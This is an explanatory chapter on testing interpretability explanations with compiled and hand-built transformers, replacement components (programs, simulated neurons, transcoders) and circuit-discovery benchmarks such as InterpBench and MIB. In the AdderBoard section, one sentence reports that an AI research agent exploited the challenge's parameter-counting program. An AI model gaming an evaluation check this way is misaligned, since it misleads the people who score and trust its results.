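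Tracr counts selected tokens in two stages. First, an attention head attends equally to the w selected tokens and the start token, reading a value of 1 from the start token and 0 from the others. Its output is x = 1/(1 + w). The next MLP layer then recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. With two selected tokens, x is 1/3, and the MLP layer computes 3 − 1 = 2.

Other steps have no general solution within a single head. Suppose an explanation claims that a head attends equally to every token that meets condition A or condition B. A head can add the scores for the two conditions, which would work for "A and B". Tokens that meet both conditions score 2, the others score at most 1, and multiplying the scores by 100 gives practically all the weight to the tokens with a 2. The same sum fails for "A or B", because a token that meets only one condition should get as much weight as a token that meets both,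 but it gets almost none.

Lindner and colleagues prove that, when the two conditions depend on separate variables, no other choice of scores solves this problem except in special cases. The problem affected a sorting program by Weiss and colleagues that used "or" to handle repeated numbers. Lindner and colleagues replaced it with a program that makes the numbers distinct by adding a small multiple of each number's position to it. Both programs sort the list, but Tracr can build only the second. Similarly, a researcher who described a head in a trained network as computing "A or B" would have to find out what the head was doing instead, or which other components were helping it.

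### What Tracr leaves out

Lindner and colleagues describe limits on what Tracr can express, how efficient its networks are and how closely they resemble trained ones.

RASP programs map input sequences to sequences of definite outputs, whereas a language model produces probabilities for the next token. Many components of language models make certain tokens somewhat more or less likely, as the Name Mover and Negative Name Mover Heads do in GPT-2 small, and RASP cannot describe this. RASP's selections are also all or nothing, while a trained head can attend to one token slightly more than another.

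Tracr reserves space for each variable in every layer, even if only one layer uses it. Trained models probably use space more efficiently by reusing the same dimensions for several features.

Networks compiled by Tracr differ from trained models in several ways. Tracr builds layers from hand-designed templates and aligns each variable with the coordinates of the residual stream, so a researcher can read the variables directly from the activations, which is rarely possible in trained models. The compiled networks also have no layer normalisation, so they lack the rescaling that accounts for some self-repair in language models. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) add in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* that compiled weights are mostly zeros, while trained weights are dense and unstructured.

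Better compilers could remove many of these limits, but Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. Compiled networks will always be simpler than trained ones, and Lindner and colleagues recommend treating good results on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for interpretability methods.

### Hand-built and trained networks for addition

Addition allows a direct comparison of hand-built and trained networks. In 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos set up AdderBoard, a public challenge to make the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. Entries must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, and the checking program also tests ten difficult cases, such as sums with the longest possible chains of carries. The network must output the digits one at a time, and the surrounding code must not do any of the addition.

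The challenge ranks trained networks separately from "hand-coded" ones, whose weights the entrant worked out analytically. By April 2026 the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62. Two other accounts report smaller networks. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed and credits the AI model Claude as co-author, reports a trained network with 57 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that designed a 5-parameter network from the rules of the challenge in an eight-minute run that cost $1.05.

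| Network | How the weights were set | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry by the coding agent Claude Code | Training | 6,080 | 100% |
| First entry by the coding agent Codex | Training | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Smallest trained entry, April 2026 | Training | 62 | 100% |
| MicroAdder | Training | 57 | 100% |
| Smallest hand-coded entry, April 2026 | Analysis | 10 | 100% |
| Infinity Machine | Analysis, by an AI agent | 5 | 100% |

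These sizes are less exact than they look, because the rules count each distinct number once, however often it appears in the weights, and don't count fixed position encodings. *TinyAdder* describes a hand-built network with 9 parameters and acknowledges that the network pushes the rules by reusing numbers aggressively. The AI agent exploited the program that counts parameters in the session after the one that produced the 5-parameter network.

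The gap between trained and hand-built networks is still too large to be explained by how parameters are counted. Zarechnev compared his trained network with hand-built ones of 36 to 40 parameters and concluded that training needed about 1.4 times as many. His network has 5.7 times as many parameters as the 10-parameter entry. He attributes the extra parameters partly to normalisation weights that training cannot do without, and partly to learned thresholds, which are less sharp than hand-set ones and need more parameters to approximate.

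A hand-built network shows that suitable weights exist, but training can still fail to find them. At around 75 parameters, only about one in ten of Zarechnev's training runs learned to add. When he included many more sums with long carries and phased the extra ones out on a fixed schedule, all three runs of a 74-parameter version succeeded.

The hand-built entries don't all use the same algorithm either. Many match up the digits in each column and apply a threshold to find the carry, as in the example of 47 + 85. Position encodings that repeat every 11 places make the matching easy. If each number has ten digits followed by a separator, corresponding digits are 11 places apart and so have the same encoding.

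A hand-coded entry with 36 parameters weights the digits by place value instead. Its attention scores fall by log(10) with each step back through the sequence, so each digit gets a tenth of the weight of the digit after it. A head with these weights can add up several digits of a number at once, as in 4 × 10 + 7 = 47. Both designs scored 100%. Someone who had built only one of them could have taken its success as confirmation that a trained network adds that way.

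It is hard to say how the trained networks add, even at this size. Zarechnev's introduction claims that a one-layer network can't pass carries along through its earlier outputs and must predict them by looking ahead at the input digits. Yet he later reports that his 57-parameter network does pass carries through its outputs, and calls this a qualitatively different mechanism. The worked example above shows that this method is possible when the units digit comes first, but no hand-built adder can show whether the trained network uses it. That requires examining the trained network's own weights and activations.

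### What a working or failing network shows

If a hand-built network works, the steps built into it are enough to produce the behaviour in that architecture, at least on the inputs tested. Papailiopoulos describes a hand-coded adder as "a constructive proof" that the architecture can represent addition. But the builder may have added steps that the original explanation lacked. The rule for recovering a carry from the previous digit, for example, filled a gap in the claim about adding on paper, and a trained network that adds in columns might fill it differently.

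If the network fails, the explanation may lack a step or the builder may have made a mistake. Running the algorithm as an ordinary program helps to distinguish these cases. The algorithm is at fault if the program also gives wrong answers, and the translation into weights is at fault if only the network does. Compilers can cause translation faults too, and Thurnherr and Riesen found that Tracr produces errors on some valid RASP programs. A step may also be mathematically sound but impossible for the component that is supposed to carry it out, as with "A or B" in a single attention head. This counts against the explanation itself, although a small change might fix it.

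Neither result establishes how the trained network works. Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers on the tasks they had written programs for, and compared the heads' attention patterns with those of the programs. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the similarity varied between tasks, and that the trained pattern for reversing a sequence only partly matched the program's.

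Lindner and colleagues found a similar difference in a network that began as an exact copy of a program. They compressed compiled networks by training a single matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and kept all the other weights fixed. They also trained the matrix to preserve each layer's output. The network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens still worked almost perfectly with 6 dimensions instead of 14. The sorting network also stayed nearly perfectly accurate, but the average similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The compiled network had stored each number's target position as a category, with a separate direction for each position, while the compressed one appeared to store it as a single quantity. Training changed the encoding even under these tight constraints, and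 a network trained from scratch has far more freedom to depart from the program a researcher has in mind.

Thurnherr and Riesen's experiments give some idea of how often different programs behave alike. They generated random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and ran 10,000 of them on 1,000 inputs. About 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, although only about 5% had identical code. In one pair, one program replaced negative numbers with their absolute value and the other replaced them with zero. This made no difference because the step acted on a count, which is never negative. Random programs are a poor guide to the algorithms that people propose for trained networks, and many of the differences may be as trivial as this one. Still, for any of these matching pairs, successfully building a network from one program could not have shown which program was right.

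A construction test is more decisive when the built network and the trained one give different outputs. For example, a network built to follow the three-step account of GPT-2 small would fail on sentences that mention Mary twice, where the trained network usually still gives her name the higher probability. If the builder had implemented the three steps correctly, this difference would count against the account, no matter how closely the two networks matched on ordinary sentences.

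## Replacing part of a trained model with a built part

Researchers can combine ablation with construction by removing a component from a trained model and inserting a replacement built from the explanation being tested. If performance falls after the removal and recovers with the replacement, the proposed computation can do at least part of the original component's job.

### Measuring restored performance

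The test has four steps:

1. Measure the intact model's performance on a task.
2. Ablate the component and measure again.
3. Insert the built part, leave all the other weights unchanged, and measure a third time.
4. Calculate how much of the lost performance the built part restores:

restored share = (with replacement − ablated) / (intact − ablated).

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when intact, 50% with the component ablated and 82% with the replacement. Ablation lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points and the replacement recovered 32 of them, so the restored share is 32/40 = 80%.

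Like the faithfulness ratio, this score depends on the ablation method. In the table, the intact model stays at 90% and the replacement at 82%, and only the result of the ablation changes.

| Accuracy after ablation | Restored share |
|---|---|
| 50% | (82 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 80% |
| 80% | (82 − 80) / (90 − 80) = 20% |
| 85% | (82 − 85) / (90 − 85) = −60% |

Suppose the first row comes from zero ablation and the second from mean ablation. A part that always outputs the component's average would then raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, restoring 75% of the lost accuracy without computing anything. The built part's score of 80%, measured against zero ablation, is barely better. The last row shows that the score also becomes unstable when the ablation does little damage.

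A built part is harder to get right than a free-standing copy because it has to fit a model its builder did not design. In a copy of the name-completion circuit, the builder could mark a repeated name with a 1 in a spare direction of the residual stream and set up the later heads to read it. In GPT-2 small, the S-Inhibition Heads would probably not respond to that mark, because training fitted them to the signals that the earlier heads send. A built part must produce those signals in the right direction and at the right strength. However, the trained model still does every other step, so replacing one component leaves the explanation of the others untested.

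Lindner and colleagues suggested using compiled components in this way, and hoped that researchers would gradually build a library of programs representing what they understand about neural networks. Tracr compiles whole transformers, so someone would first have to adapt it to produce single parts. Lindner and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on the transformer that learned modular addition, in which replacing components with idealised versions could improve the model's performance, and they regard this as strong evidence for the explanation. However, an improvement would put the restored share above 100%, so the original components must also do something the idealised ones leave out, even if they only add noise.

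### Attention heads replaced by short programs

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced attention heads in language models with short Python programs. They recorded which tokens each head attended to in a collection of simple stories and gave a summary to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a function to predict the head's attention weights from the text. After one round of corrections, they had 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150.

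To compare a program with a head, they divided the overlap between the two sets of attention weights by their combined extent:

similarity = sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights,

taking the smaller and the larger of the two weights for each pair of tokens. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all its weight on the first, the similarity is 0.7 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.54.

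The program that best matched a head was written for a different head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 small and 99.9% in TinyLlama-1.1B. Hayes and colleagues inserted the best match from the library, whichever head it was written for, starting with the heads whose programs fitted best.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which is 20 for a model that typically gives the actual next token a probability of 1/20, and lower for a better model. The smallest average increase they report after replacing a quarter of the heads is 16%, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to about 23. They also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found no significant loss of accuracy with up to 30–40% of heads replaced.

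Hayes and colleagues also tried deleting the same heads, which gives a needed baseline for these results. In GPT-2 small and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did at every level tested. In TinyLlama there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. They think many of the heads they replaced first are "attention sinks", which attend mostly to the first token and contribute little. A program can easily describe such heads, but deleting them also does little harm.

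On the multiple-choice questions, replacing heads with programs gave nearly the same accuracy as deleting them, until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 small and a third in TinyLlama. The restored share is almost meaningless in that range because deletion lowers accuracy so little. Hayes and colleagues overstate the results for these two models when they conclude that their method can almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of heads. They also used only 200 questions per set, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and they could easily miss small losses.

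As another control, they gave heads randomly chosen programs of the wrong type. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads, which is far worse than deletion. This is probably because the wrong program makes a head copy information from tokens it would normally ignore. The control shows that the choice of program matters, but a program can easily do better than these wrong ones just by doing no harm. Deletion is therefore the better baseline for judging whether a program does anything useful.

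The programs replace only the part of each head that determines which tokens it attends to. The trained weights still determine what the head copies from those tokens. A program could therefore restore performance even if nobody knew what information the head was moving.

### Neurons simulated from verbal explanations

A verbal explanation can also serve as a replacement if something can turn it into activations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 texts on which a neuron in GPT-2 XL was active, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then received only the explanation and a new text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the explanation's score as the correlation between the predicted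 and real activations.

A correlation can be perfect even if every predicted activation is twice the real one. It also doesn't measure whether the neuron affects the model's output. Bills and colleagues therefore used a second score, based on ablation, which Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* calls the gold standard. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint.

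The divergence is zero for the intact model, so the formula for the restored share becomes

restored share = 1 − (divergence with simulated activations / divergence after ablation).

If ablating the neuron causes a divergence of 0.020 and simulating it causes 0.015, the explanation restores 25%. Most neurons have little effect on any given prediction, so both divergences are likely to be small.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Only about 1,700 of the roughly 300,000 explained neurons (0.6%) had a correlation score of at least 0.8.

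Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 of these best-explained neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They wrote sentences containing words that fit each explanation, and collected other sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons responded to only 64% of the words that should have activated them, and only 50% of the strings that did activate them fit the explanation. For instance, the "days of the week" neuron responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and was active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

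High correlation scores can hide errors like these because Bills and colleagues calculated each score from ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in 0.1% of texts, the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

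The explanation would usually get a perfect score, although it is wrong about half the words it names. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the original score and Huang and colleagues' measure of accuracy was −0.1. All 300 had high scores, so the score may still be useful for telling good explanations from very bad ones.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations imply. For example, GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly, and a researcher might claim that a certain neuron represents the year. If so, replacing the neuron's activation with the one it has on a prompt about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons had this kind of effect. The result counts against the claim that a single neuron carries the concept, but the model may spread the concept over many neurons,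 and then swapping one that contributes would still do little. They also doubt that single neurons are the right unit to explain.

### Replacements that researchers train

Researchers can also train a replacement to imitate the original part and try to explain it afterwards, instead of writing one from an explanation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) does this for MLP layers in language models, using replacements called *transcoders*. A transcoder receives the same input as the MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. It has many more units than the layer has neurons, but a penalty during training keeps all but a few of them inactive on any given token. Researchers call these units features and hope that each one has a single recognisable meaning.

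In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of a model at once with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for an 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on each token.

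With this transcoder in place of the MLP layers, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excluded easy cases, where the two models would probably have agreed more often, but also the original's mistakes. The models disagreed partly because small errors accumulate. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations altered by its own earlier errors.

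To study a particular prompt, they therefore add an error term to the transcoder's reconstruction of each MLP output, equal to the original output minus the reconstruction. If an MLP layer contributes 10 in some direction and the features supply 8, the error term supplies the other 2. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. The corrected model then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly.

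This match would be just as good if the features supplied only 1 and the error term supplied 9, so it is not evidence that the features explain anything. The important measure is how much of the output depends on the error terms, which have no explanation and no inputs of their own. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output traced back through features to the input tokens, and the rest started at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure was 37%. When the prompt was a disguised request for malicious software, nearly everything active on the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

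Because the replacement model holds the attention weights fixed, it also doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular word. For example, in the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the original model predicts "Sally" because an attention head finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The replacement model shows only that the information came from "Sally". Hayes and colleagues' programs, by contrast, describe where a head attends but still rely on trained weights for the content it passes on.

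Even a perfect learned replacement would need an explanation. A transcoder can work without anyone understanding it, whereas writing a program requires stating what it does. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one feature in an addition circuit as detecting sums that end in 5, but it detected pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9. The mistake did not affect the replacement model's output, because the model does not use the label to compute it.

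### The right outputs from a different computation

A transcoder can also get every training example right by a method that the original layer does not use. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a simple case, which he presents as preliminary. The original network takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

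For an input of 3, the first neuron outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. For an input of −3, the second neuron outputs 3. A transcoder trained to imitate the network on random inputs learns nearly the same solution.

Olah then made one input p, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear repeatedly in the training data. With p making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

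p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b),

where λ and b are learned numbers. If λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 on p and outputs exactly p, which is correct because all the values in p are already positive. The original network has no neuron that recognises p. The transcoder memorised it because the penalty favours few active features, and one feature can handle p where the normal solution needs three.

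A small change in the input reveals the difference. If the first value of p rises from 1 to 1.1, the original network's first output rises to 1.1 and the others stay at 1. The memorising feature would raise all three outputs to 1.1, because it responds to the sum of the three inputs. Olah therefore tried penalising differences in how the two networks' outputs respond to small changes in each input. This removed the memorising feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted. He doubts that an exact match would be desirable in a real model, where neurons that represent several things at once would add irrelevant responses.

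Cross-layer transcoders can also diverge from the original model because their features can skip steps. Suppose one MLP layer computes an intermediate result and a later one uses it to compute the answer. A feature at the first layer can learn to supply the later layer's output directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model of true-or-false logic whose mechanism is known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the same risk. Their method produces shorter, more readable chains, partly by merging features that repeat across layers, but it can hide cases where these features reinforce one another.

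They looked for such differences by making the same change to activations in the original and the error-corrected model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Two models that agree exactly on an unaltered prompt can therefore respond differently to the same intervention, so an explanation drawn from the replacement model needs checking in the original.

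### Errors that later layers or test inputs hide

Matching the original layer by layer limits how far a replacement can diverge. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. A test that measures only the model's final performance is less strict, because later layers may not use everything the component outputs. Palumbo and colleagues saw this in their satisfiability network, where replacing neurons with a description that often got their states wrong hardly changed the network's answers. Self-repair can also compensate for a poor replacement, as it does for an ablated component.

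Comparing the built part's output directly with the original's would reveal these errors, but only on the inputs tested. If the absolute-value network were tested only on positive numbers, a part that copied its input would pass, even though it would fail on negative numbers. Hayes and colleagues selected their programs using simple stories and measured perplexity on the same kind of text. The multiple-choice questions covered other material, but deleting the heads that were replaced first did so little damage there that the questions hardly tested those heads' programs.

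Researchers can also test a replacement by altering an earlier layer. A trained head reads the residual stream, so its attention may shift when earlier components write something different. Hayes and colleagues' programs read the original text, so their attention weights would stay the same. Some can use an external grammar parser to find the relevant words. A program may therefore predict a head's attention correctly without computing it from the information the head uses.

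## Checking ablation methods on networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can also test an ablation method by running it on a network they built. They know which connections produce its behavior, so they can count the connections the method finds, misses and wrongly includes. Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary trained model, so researchers can't measure how much of it the method has found.

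### Automated circuit discovery

This check is most useful for automated methods, which search a network's graph without anyone examining each part. Conmy and colleagues introduced one of the best known, ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), in 2023. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, one edge at a time. It replaces each edge's signal with the value from another input and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

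ACDC has to run the model once for every edge, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching needs only two ordinary runs and a backward pass, which calculates how steeply the output responds to each activation. For an edge from component u to component v, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give the estimate as

estimated effect = (a − a′) × slope of m with respect to v's input,

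where a is u's output on the ordinary input, a′ is its output on the altered input, and m is the performance metric.

The estimate from edge attribution patching (EAP) can be wrong when the metric doesn't change linearly with the signal. Suppose the metric m equals the signal a up to a limit of 1, and the replacement lowers a from 3 to 0. The metric falls by 1, but the slope at a = 3 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. A variant called EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, which average the slope at several points between the two values. Here the slope is 1 for a third of the distance and 0 for the rest, so the estimated effect is about 3 × 1/3 = 1.

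Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off without harming performance, with a penalty that favours keeping few components.

### Counting the edges

Two scores describe how well a method's circuit matches the true one:

precision = correct edges in the method's circuit / all edges in the method's circuit

recall = correct edges in the method's circuit / all edges in the true circuit.

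Suppose a network has 100 edges, and 10 of them form the true circuit. A method returns 12 edges, 8 of them correct, so it has missed 2 and wrongly included 4. Its precision is 8/12 = 67% and its recall is 8/10 = 80%.

Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. If it were low enough for a method to return all 100 edges, recall would be 100% and precision 10%. Researchers therefore often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the method ranks a random circuit edge above a random edge from outside the circuit, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

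A method can have a high AUROC but low precision when the circuit is a small part of the network. Suppose 10 edges belong to the circuit and 1,000 do not. A method that finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly includes 5% of the others returns 59 edges, so its precision is 9/59, or about 15%.

Without a built network, researchers have had to treat circuits found by hand as the correct answer. *IBCircuit* (2026) still does this for GPT-2 small. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tested how reliable that answer is for the IOI circuit by replacing each component's activation with its value on another sentence. On average, this changed the model's answer 2.8% of the time for components in the circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, but some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. Replacing the activation of the first MLP layer changed the answer 99.9% of the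 time, yet the reference circuit leaves this layer out, so a method that correctly included it would get a lower precision score.

### Compiled networks as test cases

Networks compiled by Tracr have an exactly known circuit, but they are poor substitutes for trained networks because most of their weights are zero and their variables are stored separately. They lack superposition, in which several features are stored in overlapping directions. A method that only listed the components with nonzero weights would do well on a compiled network but be useless on a trained one. Gupta and colleagues note that compressing the residual stream doesn't solve this problem, because components that are entirely zero stay zero.

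Compiled networks also require someone to write the programs. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers and tested whether language models could write such programs. GPT-4-turbo, given 20 example programs and up to five attempts per task, got 57 of 101 test programs right (56%). It got 96% right when asked to write the same algorithms in Python. Claude 3 Opus got 46% of the RASP programs right. Both models date from 2024, and the AI agent that designed a 5-parameter adder in 2026 suggests that these figures are out of date, although its task was different.

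Thurnherr and Scheurer consider compiled networks suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. They reason that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on simpler, compiled ones. This is doubtful for methods that use gradients. Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100, so a small change in a score hardly affects where a head attends. The gradient can therefore be almost zero even for an edge that the network needs.

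### Strict interchange intervention training

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with ordinary-looking weights and a known circuit, so they trained new transformers to follow compiled ones. They assign each component of the compiled network to a component of the new one. During training, they make the same interchange intervention in both networks and penalise the new one if its output differs from the compiled one's. An earlier method, interchange intervention training, used only this penalty and one for wrong answers on ordinary inputs.

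The earlier method never intervenes on components outside the prescribed circuit, so they can still affect the answer. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and its output is the sum of three components. Component A, the only one in the circuit, computes 3x + 2, while B and C output x and −x. The answer is always right, and swapping A's activation gives the predicted result because B and C still cancel. But if the input is 1 and a researcher replaces B's activation with its value for the input 4, the output becomes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5.

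Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a penalty for this. Its loss has three terms:

| Term | Intervention during training | What the term penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange loss | Swap matching components in both networks | A difference between the two outputs |
| Strictness loss | Swap a component outside the circuit | Any departure from the correct output |
| Behaviour loss | None | Wrong answers on ordinary inputs |

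In the example, the strictness loss would penalise the output of 8 and push B and C towards having no effect.

InterpBench, the resulting collection, contains 86 networks. Gupta and colleagues based 85 of them on compiled programs, 59 of which came from TracrBench. They based the other on a simplified IOI circuit with one head for each of three roles. They gave the new networks up to four attention heads per layer so that some heads would lie outside the circuit. They ran their evaluation on 16 of the program-based networks and the IOI network.

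SIIT networks have weights much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr networks do. On one task, the KL divergence between the distribution of weights in one layer and that of an ordinarily trained network was 0.16 for SIIT and 6.87 for Tracr. ACDC also behaved more like it did on ordinary networks when it was run on SIIT networks than when it was run on Tracr networks.

It is less certain that the prescribed circuit is the whole mechanism. Swapping one component outside the circuit at a time almost never changed the output. But when Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit at once, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. In the network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, no output stayed within 0.05 of the right value. One possible reason is that training had swapped outside components only one at a time, so removing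 them all created unfamiliar activations. Another is that outside components supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on, which the strictness loss allows. In either case, the true circuit would fail an ordinary sufficiency test in some of these networks.

Gupta and colleagues changed the training for the 69 networks they added later. They gave each outside component a 50% chance of being swapped and made all the swaps together. They intended this to stop some outside components from acting as backups for others.

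### Scores on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 networks and compared their AUROC scores. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from another method, with the p-value for the difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
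| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and the node version of subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and the node version, so the known circuits made the test more informative. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but with only 16 networks, the lack of a significant difference does not establish that.

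EAP's low score may be due more to the networks than to the method. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in the SIIT networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every intervention test. Ordinary models might not have such small gradients.

A method that never intervenes can also do well on these networks. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) record activations on ordinary inputs and use linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. On InterpBench, their method was as accurate as EAP and EAP-IG with much less computation. Finding the circuit this way may be easier in a network with only one task, where correlated activity is likely to come from the circuit. In a language model, two components may be correlated because both respond to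 the same feature of the text, even if neither affects the other.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests circuit-finding methods on ordinary language models as well as on a network with a known circuit. It has one track for circuits and another for methods such as DAS that look for variables in activations. The circuit track uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Part of the test data is private so that entrants can't tune their methods to it.

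For the language models, the benchmark measures the normalised faithfulness f of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It then combines the results into two scores:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve of f against the share of edges kept. Higher is better.
- **Circuit–model distance (CMD)** is the area between that curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

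Suppose f is 0.5 for circuits with up to 20% of the edges and 1.2 for larger ones. Then CPR is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.06, and CMD is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26. The excess over 1 improves CPR but counts as an error in CMD.

Both scores depend mostly on large circuits, although researchers usually want small ones. If a method's circuits had zero faithfulness with fewer than 2% of the edges and perfect faithfulness with more, its exact CMD would be 0.02, among the best in the benchmark.

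EAP-IG did best on average when it interpolated between the encodings of the two inputs. Interpolating between activations layer by layer gave similar CMD scores but took longer. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library with 13 circuit-finding methods, still recommended EAP-IG as the default.

In a shared task on the benchmark later in 2025, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, reports that one team averaged the edge scores of four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. This is a gain in performance, but the circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the model does. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its method lowered CMD on IOI in Qwen-2.5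 from 0.02 to 0.01, but its CMD on the multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. None of the entries has a score on the network with a known circuit, so these results don't show whether the methods find more of the right edges.

### Whether the results carry over to trained models

Testing an ablation method on a network with a known mechanism can reveal errors that cannot be detected otherwise. Mueller and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether a circuit in an ordinary model is complete. Gupta and colleagues add that their small networks should be an easy test, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to give faithful circuits in the most capable models.

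The main objection is that a planted circuit may differ from one that arises in ordinary training. Each InterpBench network is very small and runs one algorithm, while a language model does many things with the same components. SIIT also discourages some features that make ablation misleading. Its strictness loss penalises any contribution from outside the circuit, and the later version penalises backups outside it. A method that can't handle self-repair can therefore still do well on InterpBench.

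The size of the effects supports the objection. In 11 of the 16 main networks, swapping any component of the circuit changed practically every answer, while swapping components outside it had almost no effect. In GPT-2 small, the average effects for the two groups were 2.8% and 0.9%, so the groups are much harder to tell apart.

MIB gives a more direct comparison because Mueller and colleagues ran the same methods on ordinary models and on an IOI network they had trained with SIIT. The table lists some of the results. "Exact patching" tests every edge separately, and "information flow" scores edges by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input, without intervening.

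| Method | AUROC, planted IOI circuit (higher is better) | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
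| Information flow | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

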